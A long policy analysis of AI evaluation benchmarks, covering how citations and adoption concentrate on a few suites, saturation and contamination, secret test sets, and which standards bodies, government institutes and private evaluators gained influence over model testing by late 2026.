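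Cohen and Marcireau calculated how unequally each year's new citations were divided among datasets at least a year old. The Gini coefficient rose quickly at first and then more slowly, reaching a high of 0.65 in 2025. Each year, there were about 14 citing papers for every new dataset. The median paper cited one dataset, but some of the papers that cited the most were surveys listing dozens.

The number of new datasets dropped in 2025, perhaps partly because Cohen and Marcireau stopped collecting data before the end of the year. They suggest that the drop may help explain the high Gini. This seems unlikely, because the 2025 Gini excludes datasets published that year, which were too new to count, and includes the many published in 2024.

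The neuromorphic data are good evidence that more datasets don't automatically lead to more equal use. They don't prove that the leading datasets increased their share, because adding little-used datasets can raise the Gini by itself, and Cohen and Marcireau don't report an HHI. The data also measure citations rather than actual use.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of cost. Testing that would require a sudden change in cost, such as free computing for new suites in one subject but not in another, and a record of who switched suites. The existing data are evidence only that the growth in the number of suites so far has not greatly weakened the leading ones.

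### Helping new suites get used

Funders could try to make suites easier to adopt as well as easier to create, which might work better. In the adoption example, the better rival failed to replace the incumbent because nobody wanted to switch alone, and making suites easier to write didn't change that.

Sharing results is one way for evaluators to avoid paying for the same tests again. Hugging Face argues that companies, universities and auditors often run overlapping models on overlapping suites, then publish a single score that nobody else can build on. Hugging Face supports Every Eval Ever, which provides a common format for detailed results. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, the project also has software that converts results from popular leaderboards and checks submissions before adding them.

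A shared database of results could help a new suite by spreading the cost of its first comparisons among several groups. But it also makes established suites more useful, because they have many more results to share. To favour new suites, a funder would have to pay specifically for runs on them. A modest grant could cover even an expensive suite, which costs about $95,000 to run on ten models.

Maintenance is another good use of money, because researchers often publish a dataset and move on. Longjohn and colleagues recommend that repositories require a named contact for each dataset and give every revision a version number. Without such practices, several slightly different versions of the famous Iris dataset of flower measurements circulated for years, so scores from different papers weren't necessarily comparable.

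Correcting a dataset isn't enough if users don't notice the correction. A widely used dataset on German bank customers had wrong or mixed-up descriptions for eight of its variables. The housing variable, for example, had the labels for owning, renting and living rent-free attached to the wrong numbers. The researcher Groemping traced the original sources and donated a corrected version in 2019, but Longjohn and colleagues note that the faulty version has been popular in research. The corrected version was free to download, so cost can't have been the main reason people used the faulty one.

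Repositories can influence such choices when people are looking for a dataset. After the creators of Tiny Images withdrew it for containing offensive material, Papers With Code put a warning on the dataset's page that nobody should use it. A repository could also direct users from a saturated suite to a newer one. That would help the newer suite but give the repository considerable power over which suites people adopt.

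Cebrian and colleagues suggest funding audits of suites, along with suites that several institutions develop together. An audit can give a little-known team some evidence that its work is sound, and it can expose faults in a suite that people use mainly out of habit. Wang and colleagues' AI auditor makes auditing cheaper, but it isn't reliable enough to work alone. On Terminal-Bench 2, it found 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers had identified independently, and 58 percent of its findings matched that list. Some of the other findings were real faults that the maintainers had missed.

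Audits don't necessarily weaken incumbents. A well-funded steward can correct its tasks, as Terminal-Bench's maintainers set out to do, and improve its reputation. Audits may have more effect in safety testing, where faults were most common and developers share hardly any suites. A well-audited safety suite wouldn't have to displace a popular rival, but if it succeeded, it would concentrate adoption in an area that now has little common practice.

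Rotating suites deal with wear by replacing some of their questions at regular intervals. LiveBench does this every month, but one team runs it. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes PeerBench, a system in which many contributors would write secret questions and review each other's work. Models would take the tests under identical conditions, and the organisers would publish questions after retiring them. Any team that paid for the computing could submit a model.

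Under Cebrian and colleagues' formula, rotating the questions protects whoever runs the suite. Fresh questions keep the suite's debt low while its authority keeps growing, so newcomers lose the opening that saturation would have given them. Keeping the questions private adds to this advantage. Wohnig and colleagues themselves warn that private suites give their curators control over access, updates and scoring.

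They propose spreading that control among a network of reviewers, whose influence would depend on their record. But they also want all benchmarks to operate under a single governance framework, with common rules and a shared leaderboard. If PeerBench grew beyond its current prototype, developers who disliked its rules would have few comparable tests to turn to, even if hundreds of people wrote its questions.

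## Which institutions are gaining official standing in AI evaluation?

A developer can leave a popular test suite out of its release announcement and risk only awkward questions, but it has much less choice about a test that a regulator requires, a customer writes into a contract or a government uses to decide whether a model may be sold. By late 2026, several institutions had some power of this kind over AI evaluation.

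| Institution | What it does | How its evaluations can count | Main limit in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | Writes international AI standards | Governments cite them, or buyers ask for certificates | Series on testing AI unfinished |
| IEEE | Writes AI standards, many on ethics | Buyers use them, or ISO and IEC adopt them | No formal role in EU law |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Writes standards for the EU's AI Act | Products that follow them enjoy a presumption of conformity | One harmonised standard so far |
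| EU AI Office | Enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models | Legal power to question developers and evaluate models | No harmonised standards for these models |
| US government, including CAISI | Tests models before release | Agreements with developers, backed by export controls | Secret framework without its own statute |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models before release | Agreements with developers | Cannot block a release |
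| Chinese regulators | Register public AI services | Registration is a condition of release | Covers only services offered in China |
| METR and other private evaluators | Test models independently | Developers act on the results or publish them | Developers decide who gets access |

The European and Chinese bodies rely on laws written for AI. The American government has used powers that Congress created for other purposes.

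### Written standards from SC 42 and IEEE

ISO and IEC formed their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, in 2017, and ANSI holds its secretariat. In July 2026 it had 44 published standards and 48 in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. The published standards cover subjects such as terminology, data quality and the robustness of neural networks. Much of the work on evaluation was still in development, including the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI and standards for evaluating language systems and for measuring how well a system classifies or recommends things.

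SC 42 has been slow to turn to measurement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) observed in 2024 that few of SC 42's projects concerned measurement and that none dealt with how deployed AI systems affect society. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) repeats both points and adds that AI standards often lag behind the products they cover, especially in generative AI. Lane also finds no shared method for checking whether standards achieve their goals, so it would be hard to prove that SC 42's work makes AI safer.

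A finished testing standard would probably leave the test questions to individual suites, but it could still make scores easier to compare by setting rules for how much of a suite companies run and how many attempts they average. OpenAI long reported its SWE-bench Verified scores on a subset of 477 tasks, while Anthropic's later scores covered all 500. A model that solved 80 percent of the smaller set could score anywhere from 76 to 81 percent on the full set, depending on the 23 missing tasks. Companies have also averaged their scores over different numbers of attempts.

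Customers can already use contracts to ask suppliers for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for how an organisation manages AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit companies and issue these certificates. But the certificate covers the supplier's management system, so a company can hold one regardless of how its model scores on safety tests.

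IEEE has no national secretariats for this work, because its members join working groups as individuals. The European Commission describes IEEE as very active in AI standards, particularly on ethics. IEEE 7000, from 2021, sets out a process for addressing ethical concerns during system design, and IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency that a tester can check. ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000 in 2022, which again gave IEEE international recognition through its older partners. IEEE has also started work on a standard for evaluating large language models.

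### Europe's late standards

The European committee on AI, JTC 21, began work on 1 June 2021. The Danish national body, Danish Standards, runs its secretariat. In 2024 Danish Standards also ran three of the committee's working groups and described itself as holding "a central position in the European work". The British and French national bodies ran others.

The European Commission asked for standards to support the AI Act in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Status of JTC 21 Activities*, the committee, JTC 21, hoped to finish in two years instead of the usual three to five. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the committee missed both that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

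Smith attributes the delay partly to the difficulty of the subject and partly to the committee, which is one of the largest and most diverse in European standardisation. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international work. The missing standards were one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. Some of these rules will now apply from December 2027 and the rest from August 2028.

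The first harmonised standard for the Act was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It took effect 41 months after the original request and 18 months after the first deadline.

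EN 18286 covers how a provider runs its organisation. The drafts more directly about evaluation, such as those on computer vision, bias and conformity assessment, were not ready. As of July, JTC 21 had published 18 documents and had 35 in development, but the published ones include technical reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists.

Most of the leading suites test general-purpose models, for which the Commission hasn't yet requested standards. It points developers to a Code of Practice instead. Following the Code helps a company show that it complies, but only following a harmonised standard gives it a presumption of conformity.

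The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, therefore has unusual freedom to decide what counts as adequate testing. The Act allows the Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect in August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was already questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

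### Access to unreleased models

Government institutes gained influence over evaluation before they had written many standards, because developers let them test models early.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let it test their models before release, and other developers followed, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has similar arrangements. It also created Inspect, the open-source program that AstaBench and other suites run on, so the institute's software choices affect evaluators who never deal with it directly.

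An institute might receive a model three weeks before release and choose the tests, the tools and the number of attempts. If it finds that the model will help with a cyberattack when a user splits the request into small steps, the developer can fix the problem, delay the release or prepare to explain why it went ahead. If the developer fixes the problem, a private test will have changed a product with millions of users.

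The developer will probably run that test itself before its next release, and other companies that expect to face it may do the same. The test then works much like a standard, even though no committee approved it and outsiders may never see it.

This authority lasts only as long as developers keep providing access. An institute that publishes a harsh result may receive the next model later or with fewer technical details. Because access is voluntary, evaluators have a reason to be useful to companies. This can help companies find and fix problems, but it may also make evaluators cautious about what they publish.

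### The American framework becomes harder to refuse

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. According to Just Security, the order created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and called for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing models. It also provided for a government benchmark of dangerous cyber capabilities. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days for review before release, which the signed version cut to 30.

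Under one of its clauses, the order cannot be interpreted as authorising a mandatory licence. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them until 1 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got approval for a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

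The think tank argues that no single step created a licence, but that the steps together had the same effect. Companies now had reason to think the government might withdraw a model if they refused a request. Suppose a limited release would cost a company $30 million in lost sales, while a forced withdrawal would cost $200 million. The company does better to accept the limited release if it sees more than a 15 percent chance that refusing would lead to a withdrawal. The government doesn't have to threaten anyone openly, since one earlier withdrawal may be enough to raise that estimate.

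People with quite different politics also concluded that the arrangement is a de facto licensing regime. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written on the day OpenAI announced the restriction, calls it one. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) records that OpenAI itself objected to making this kind of government vetting the long-term norm.

Two articles in Just Security, however, stressed how weak the order was. One argued that courts would quickly stop any permit system without a basis in statute. The other, on pre-release review, praised the cyber benchmark as a sturdy foundation but objected that the review wasn't binding. Both points may be right about the order, but they don't settle what the government can do with export controls, which it later used.

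The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, listed basic matters that remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and who may read it. Companies can prepare for a published standard more easily than for what Axios' *AI+ Government* calls a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions.

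Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK institute could lose early access to the most advanced American models, however good its tests are. The American government would then influence evaluation in other countries without joining any standards committee.

### China and the international network

China's government has the most direct control over the release of AI products. Companies must register generative AI services before offering them to the public, which the James Madison Institute describes as a veto over which AI products citizens can use. A Chinese national standard, in force since November 2025, sets out part of the security assessment. Providers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of sampled answers must be acceptable.

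The Chinese standard sets the size of the question bank, the risks it must cover and the pass mark, but providers prepare the questions themselves. This is close to the division of labour that Roberts and Ziosi suggest between standards and suites. A provider could meet the rules on size and coverage with questions that are easy for its model, which is a weakness in their proposal too.

China also has the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions that represents the country in discussions with foreign institutes. It isn't part of the main international network, which ten members founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. That network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have tested the same models together to find out why their results differ, but the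 network can't require anyone to use a particular method. According to LawAI, more countries, including Germany, are setting up their own institutes.

### Who pays private evaluators?

METR, a non-profit based in California, tests whether models can carry out long tasks on their own and whether they could cause serious harm. It has relied mainly on donations and has not charged AI companies for its evaluations, though some have given it free access and computing credits. Not charging protects METR from the conflict of interest of being paid by the companies it evaluates, but it also limits testing to what donors will fund.

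AI developers still decide whether to let an evaluator test their models. They also control how early it gets the model, whether it can see the model's reasoning or only its answers, and what it may publish. Even a financially independent evaluator can therefore depend on the developer for nearly everything it needs to do its job.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators that includes METR, tries to improve these terms. In late 2025 it published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. AEF-1 covers the relationship between evaluator and developer and leaves the choice of tests to the evaluator. If all serious evaluators insisted on its conditions, a company could no longer get easier terms by choosing a different evaluator. But no law requires companies to accept AEF-1's conditions, and a company can also test its own model.

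Developers have their own group, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and its members fund it. It helps them share information about risks and compare their methods of testing for those risks. Members know their models better than anyone else and can adopt a new practice immediately. But they also share an interest in practices they can afford, so the Forum's endorsement is weaker evidence that a test is demanding enough.

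### What the Paris Call promises

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed a declaration in Paris on the safety of advanced models. The next day, Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) put the signatories at six countries and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits Sakana AI.

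Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions.

The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and tools. They also agree to publish their evaluation findings, except sensitive ones, in a standard format and to create a public repository for material such as benchmarking tools and test results. If they do, outsiders will find it much easier to compare results from different institutes. The declaration gives the international network a role in this work but doesn't give it the job of writing the standards.

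The promise on outside testing has more conditions. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistent with existing practices and arrangements. A company that already gives one evaluator access for two weeks could probably continue as before. Another passage more strongly commits the signatories to credible third-party evaluation and strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise, but its force depends on whether the authorities have any such standards.

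The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said that it has no means of enforcement. The declaration's supporters could fairly answer that governments can't enforce a limit until they agree on how to measure risk. The repository and the common format would be a sensible start. But Google, one of the three leading American developers, has not promised to contribute, which is a serious gap even for that purpose.

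### Who should set the rules?

The institutions in this field have different strengths, and people who want better evaluation disagree about which to build on.

One option is a single international consortium of evaluators. Developers would submit each model before release, and the consortium would test it under fixed conditions. This would make scores comparable and stop companies from trying several evaluators and publishing only the best result. If a doubtful model has a 40 percent chance of passing with any one evaluator, and the results are independent, it has a 78 percent chance of passing with at least one of three evaluators.

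A consortium could work without legal powers if companies feared looking evasive. Euro NCAP has published crash-test ratings since 1997, and car makers take part voluntarily because good ratings help them sell cars. They complained at first that no car could earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later.

But a single consortium's mistakes would affect every model it tested. If its cyber tests missed an important kind of attack, every model would pass with the same flaw. The consortium would also need governments to share tests that some of them treat as secret, which seems unlikely while the American framework is secret. A public register of all outside evaluations would stop companies from hiding bad results and still allow evaluators to disagree.

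A European evaluation taskforce would be easier to create. A small group of specialists attached to the AI Office could write methods for testing general-purpose models and revise them every few months. Europe needs this because it took more than three years to get one harmonised standard for high-risk systems and hasn't requested any for general-purpose models. The methods would have a practical effect because the AI Office could use them in its own investigations.

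The taskforce's methods wouldn't bring a presumption of conformity, however, so companies would have less reason to follow them than a harmonised standard. The AI Office might solve this by formally asking CEN and CENELEC to develop a standard from those methods. That would bring back the delay the taskforce was supposed to avoid, though the committee would at least start from tested material.

Others would give the job to government institutes, which can combine early access with classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, and don't sell the models they test. After a series of incidents with AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argued that companies' own reports haven't been enough, and called for mandatory reporting and powers to investigate. A government may also be better placed than a university to write some tests, such as the cyber benchmark in the American order.

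The main reason for caution also comes from the United States. The James Madison Institute points out that an official who controls release can demand concessions unrelated to safety, since the company earns nothing until it gets approval. The Center for American Progress worries about political favouritism and wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts. These objections apply most strongly when secret testing is combined with control over release. They would apply less to an institute that published its methods and left the release decision to a regulator.

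The last dispute is over whether private standards should govern AI at all. In a letter to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) accepted that industry supplied most of JTC 21's participants, but called this functional because technical standards need input from industry. According to Euronews (2025), the campaigners also found that corporate interests supplied 56 percent of the experts on national AI committees in France, 50 percent in the United Kingdom and 58 percent in the Netherlands.

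Setting AI standards can involve people's rights as well as engineering, for instance when deciding how much bias is acceptable in a hiring system. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, warned that standards bodies tend to focus on process, so an AI system could carry the EU's CE mark and still discriminate.

Defenders of the European approach can answer that elected legislators set the essential requirements and that the Commission reviews each standard before citing it. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* offers a different defence, preferring standards that emerge from practitioners' experience. AEI accepts that such standards emerge more slowly than a licensing regime would, but argues that they adapt as the technology changes and are far less likely to protect incumbents. That is plausible for software tools, where users notice failures quickly, but less convincing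 for rare disasters or for discrimination that the people affected can't see. The Commission's review matters most in those cases, but the measurements in the standard limit how good that review can be.

### Faster and more open drafting

NIST is trying to speed up the start of standards development. In its "zero drafts" project, which began in 2025, it collects public suggestions, writes preliminary texts on subjects including testing and evaluation, and offers them to standards bodies. Each standards body then follows its normal procedure, so national bodies or other members can still change the text.

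Zero drafts may open the early stage of standards work to more people, because those who lack the time or money to sit on a committee can comment on them. They may also give NIST, an American agency, more say over the content, because later participants will argue about wording it chose, and a first draft can decide the outcome, as in the earlier valve example.

Europe's standards bodies have focused on finishing delayed AI standards. In September 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC postponed new AI projects that the Commission hadn't requested, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). In October the board asked JTC 21 to let small groups of already active experts finish delayed drafts. It also allowed key standards to skip the final vote if national bodies had approved them at the public enquiry.

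CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that when a standard skips the vote, comments from that enquiry will go into its next version. A consumer group might therefore find a real flaw in the text, only for the standard to gain legal effect before the flaw is fixed. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary. It may be a reasonable way to get standards before the high-risk rules apply, but it favours people who were already in the drafting group.

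Outsiders have had trouble following the work. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho took up a complaint that the public could not see JTC 21's agendas, minutes or membership. The EU's highest court had ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards, but it had not ruled on drafting documents. In November Anjinho asked the Commission to improve transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

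The AI Standards Hub describes a free online tracker that shows the status and expected completion date of each draft European standard. An independent expert built it from official information because getting a clear picture had previously required access to meetings or piecing together minutes.

### Merging, dividing the field or competing?

There have been no mergers yet. The clearest division of labour is between bodies that write general methods, such as SC 42, and evaluators that test particular models. Each depends on the other, because a method is of little use until somebody applies it, and an evaluator's results are easier to trust if it follows a method that others can check.

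SC 42 and JTC 21 cooperate but also compete. JTC 21, the European committee, adopts international standards where it can, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. But ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024) reports that in 2024 the committee declined to develop two key standards for the AI Act jointly with ISO and IEC. It apparently did not want to share this work because European law would depend on the wording.

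Government institutes and private evaluators may test the same model in the same few weeks before release, and a developer with limited staff then has to decide whose requests come first. Official tests will probably take priority when time is short, because the American government can evidently threaten to delay a launch and a private evaluator like METR can't.

The strongest competition is between governments. A company that sells one model worldwide may have to satisfy the AI Office in Europe, prepare a question bank for China and pass an unpublished review in the United States. A common method could let it run one set of tests and submit the results to all three, but each government would have to accept evidence from a process it didn't control. Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris declaration, even though it lets national authorities decide which standards to recognise.

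## How well does the history of standards bodies fit AI evaluation?

Most of the best-known standards from ISO, IEC and IEEE let products work together, whereas an evaluation suite measures a product. Sharing a measure doesn't benefit people in the same way as sharing a plug design. Suites also stop being useful much sooner than standards for screw threads or shipping containers. Some of these differences should spread influence over AI evaluation, and others should concentrate it.

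### One socket, many tests

An AI developer can run one model on twenty evaluation suites and publish all twenty scores, whereas a manufacturer has to choose one plug design that fits the sockets in its market.

The earlier arithmetic on network effects shows how much it matters that developers can use more than one evaluation suite. Suppose an incumbent suite and a rival each have a merit of 5, and 80 percent of developers use the incumbent. The incumbent is worth 13 points to the next developer and the rival 7, so a developer that could use only one would choose the incumbent. A developer that can use both will add the rival, even though it is worth less than the incumbent, as long as running it costs less than 7 points.

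In practice, the second suite adds less than 7 points if it tests a similar skill to the first, and a suite for AI agents can cost thousands of dollars to run. Readers also remember only a few numbers from a release announcement. Being able to use many suites reduces the pressure to settle on one, but because of these limits, a short list that everybody reports can still form.

Cheating is harder to spot with measurement standards than with compatibility standards. Dockworkers find out that a container doesn't fit the crane the day it arrives, but customers may not notice for months that a test makes a model look better than it is, and the developer gains in the meantime. Buyers and regulators therefore have a reason to insist that a few institutions they trust maintain the tests, while developers have a reason to look for tests that favor their models. Whether influence becomes concentrated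 in a few institutions depends partly on which side chooses the tests.

Many ISO and IEC standards describe tests, which makes them closer to AI evaluation than other standards are. For example, ISO's committee on shipping containers agreed on the loads that a corner fitting must survive. One large difference is that a model can learn the answers to a test, whereas a manufacturer can't make a steel fitting stronger just by reading the test.

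### Suites that wear out

Wohnig and colleagues cite audits that found an overlap of more than 45 percent between question-answering tests and training data. In another check, GPT-4 worked out hidden MMLU answers 57 percent of the time, well above chance. High scores on such tests may therefore partly reflect memorization.

Test suites also lose their value when models improve. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that systems passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks from 2019, in about eighteen months. ARC-AGI-3 lost its value even faster, when OpenAI's score jumped from 7.8 to 99.9 percent in September 2026.

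Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text-based suites. They call a suite saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the leading models and those scores are close to the highest that anyone has achieved. Their index compares the best model with the fifth best:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / (standard error of the difference)

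The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the random error in the scores, and near 0 when it is large. It was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the 60 suites. Even among suites less than two years old, 43 percent were saturated by this measure.

These counts depend on an unusual choice by Akhtar and colleagues, who treat a suite of *n* questions as if it had only √*n* so that a few enormous suites don't distort the results. Suppose the best model scores 90 percent and the fifth best 88 percent on 10,000 questions. If all the questions count, the gap is about 4.5 standard errors and the index is practically zero. Treating the suite as 100 questions reduces the gap to less than half a standard error and raises the index to about 0.8, which they class as high saturation.

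When they used the full number of questions instead, the order of the suites changed little, but only 18 percent stayed in the same band out of five. Their ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half the suites are saturated. The index also leaves out the second half of their definition, so a suite on which all the leading models are stuck at 20 percent can count as saturated.

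Some suites last. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 series of record scores by shape, using data from before the latest language models. About 43 percent showed steady growth, 35 percent levelled off early, and the other 22 percent stayed flat and then rose sharply. Scores on a suite that looks finished may therefore rise again when a better method appears. Akhtar and colleagues found that suites written by experts tended to last longer than others of similar age.

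As the wear-out result in the earlier simulation suggested, saturation gives newcomers an opening. It also raises the price of taking it. Esposito and Zhang write the validity of a suite, meaning how well it separates leading models, as a sum over its questions:

B = sum of ω × φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here ω is the weight of a question, θ its difficulty and c the ability of the best models. The function φ is highest when θ equals c, because a question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, doesn't help distinguish between them. The last factor, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the question has leaked or developers have trained for it. As c rises, the easy questions stop contributing, and the suite needs harder ones near the limit of what models can do.

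Such questions need rare experts, so Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of the questions rises ever more steeply with difficulty. They also argue that private stewards will spend too little on them, because the public gets much of the benefit. For example, if spending *I* thousand dollars on a suite creates benefits worth 20√*I* thousand dollars, spending $100,000 would maximize the net benefit to society, but a steward that captures 30 percent of the benefit would maximize its own net benefit by spending only $9,000.

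If Esposito and Zhang are right about costs, each round of saturation favours stewards with rich backers. Their evidence includes pay data on more than a thousand professionals from the platform micro1. This data can show that experts are expensive, but not how the cost of a good question will change. Some hard questions also come from real problems at little cost, such as the recent software flaws used in OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench. I expect costs to rise most in subjects where only a person can judge the answer.

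### Secret questions and trusted stewards

A benchmark's steward can slow the leakage of its questions into training data by keeping them secret. Outsiders then can't check the questions, so they have no reason to believe the scores unless the steward already has a good reputation. Secrecy therefore favours a few established institutions. Early access to unreleased models does too, because developers have granted it mainly to government institutes and a handful of private evaluators.

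Keeping a suite secret may not protect it from saturation for long. Akhtar and colleagues found no clear difference in saturation between public and private suites, but their sample had only four private ones, far too few to conclude that secrecy doesn't work. Models can also improve at a task without seeing the questions, and secrecy can't prevent that kind of saturation.

A steward can also change a ranking by choosing which questions to keep. Wohnig and colleagues object that Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. Suppose two equally good models each solve a random half of 1,000 tasks. If the steward removes every task that the first model solves, the first scores 0 on the remaining 500 and the second scores about 50 percent. For the same reason, a new model looks much better than the models used to filter the questions.

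Esposito and Zhang suggest keeping a suite's live questions private, because publishing them makes the suite less valid. They want the steward to publish how it writes, selects and scores the questions, which makes the suite easier to trust. They also want independent governance and steady public money. These measures would make the steward's power easier to check, but would still leave that power with one institution.

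The need is greatest when a developer pays for its own test, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark, agreed to keep their partnership quiet until OpenAI released its o3 model, and that OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. The account doesn't show that OpenAI broke this promise, but readers of the first o3 scores had no chance to ask whether it had.

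Branford and Kraft also cite Meta's Llama 4, released in 2025. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different suites. Companies also wrote standards to suit their own products, as Microsoft did with Office Open XML. Rivals could still read that standard and build compatible software, but they can learn little from an inflated score.

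### What a simulation says about secrecy

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, October 2026), a Stanford-led paper, simulates the whole market around evaluation. The simulation includes six AI developers, one evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers. Each run lasts 40 rounds, with each round representing a month. It starts with four benchmark suites modelled on real ones, such as MMLU, and adds nine more along the way.

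Every developer has a level of ability in six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work. A suite's score is a weighted average of these abilities plus random error, and the published score can never fall. Developers don't know the exact weights, so they guess them from past scores and decide how to divide their budgets among research, safety and product work.

In one version of the simulation, language models play the developers, the regulator and the funders, while consumers follow fixed rules. In another, all participants follow fixed rules. A consumer group's satisfaction depends on the developer's true abilities, weighted by what that group needs. The main result is the gap between each test suite's score and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs best match what it tests.

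Dave and colleagues then compared a world of public suites with one in which all suites kept their questions and weights private. When language models made the decisions, the gap shrank on 10 of the 13 suites. It widened on Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning in all ten runs. When fixed rules made the decisions, over 50 runs, the gap shrank on nine suites.

The widening occurs because the private questions weight abilities differently from the public ones. Suppose a developer has an ability of 0.8 in reasoning and 0.5 in knowledge. A public medical suite gives 35 percent of its weight to reasoning and 65 percent to knowledge, so the developer scores 0.605. If the private version gives reasoning 55 percent, the score rises to 0.665, although neither the developer's medical knowledge nor the satisfaction of the doctors who use the model has changed. When the shift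 favors a weaker ability, the score falls and usually moves closer to satisfaction.

This depends heavily on how Dave and colleagues represent privacy. Their simulation gives private suites somewhat different weights from public ones, and the stable pattern disappeared when they kept the weights the same and changed only the reporting. In the version with fixed rules, applying the private weights to unchanged abilities reproduced 93 to 96 percent of the effect. The simulation still helped to work out which abilities developers would build up first, because the starting abilities gave the wrong direction on three suites.

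The list of suites that widen isn't fixed either. Clinical and Legal Reasoning never widened in the rule-based runs when the opening set included a suite on specialist knowledge. Four of the 13 results changed direction when Dave and colleagues measured satisfaction only among consumers who cared most about safety. They call the simulation a way to generate hypotheses, and nobody has yet tested this hypothesis on real leaderboards.

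The paper is a good warning that a private suite can measure something slightly different from the public one it replaces. It doesn't provide evidence on whether secrecy concentrates influence among stewards, because it covers only one evaluator.

### Rivals who agreed on a test

Computer makers had a similar measurement problem in the 1980s. They advertised processors by millions of instructions per second, which means little when one machine's instructions do more work than another's. Small test programs such as Dhrystone were no better, because an optimizing compiler (the software that turns a program into machine instructions) could skip much of the work.

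In 1985 the computer scientist Jim Gray and about two dozen colleagues published a test for database systems based on bank deposits and withdrawals. Vendors then advertised results from versions that left out the demanding parts, until the analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) in 1988 and agree on common rules. The same year, the workstation makers Apollo, Hewlett-Packard, MIPS and Sun founded what is now the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which built its tests from real programs.

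SPEC and TPC both rely on competitors to check each other's claims. A SPEC committee that includes rival companies reviews results before SPEC publishes them. In 2024 SPEC marked more than 2,600 results for Intel processors as breaking its rules, because Intel's compiler contained a shortcut aimed at one of the test programs. TPC requires an independent audit and a full report of the system and its price, and anyone can challenge a result within 60 days. In 2009 TPC fined Oracle $10,000 for advertising that it had beaten IBM without a published result to support the claim.

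SPEC's model is the best answer to the worry about AI developers writing their own tests. Its members also have an interest in the results, but their interests conflict, so each has a reason to expose the others. A test suite that one AI developer writes or funds alone lacks this check.

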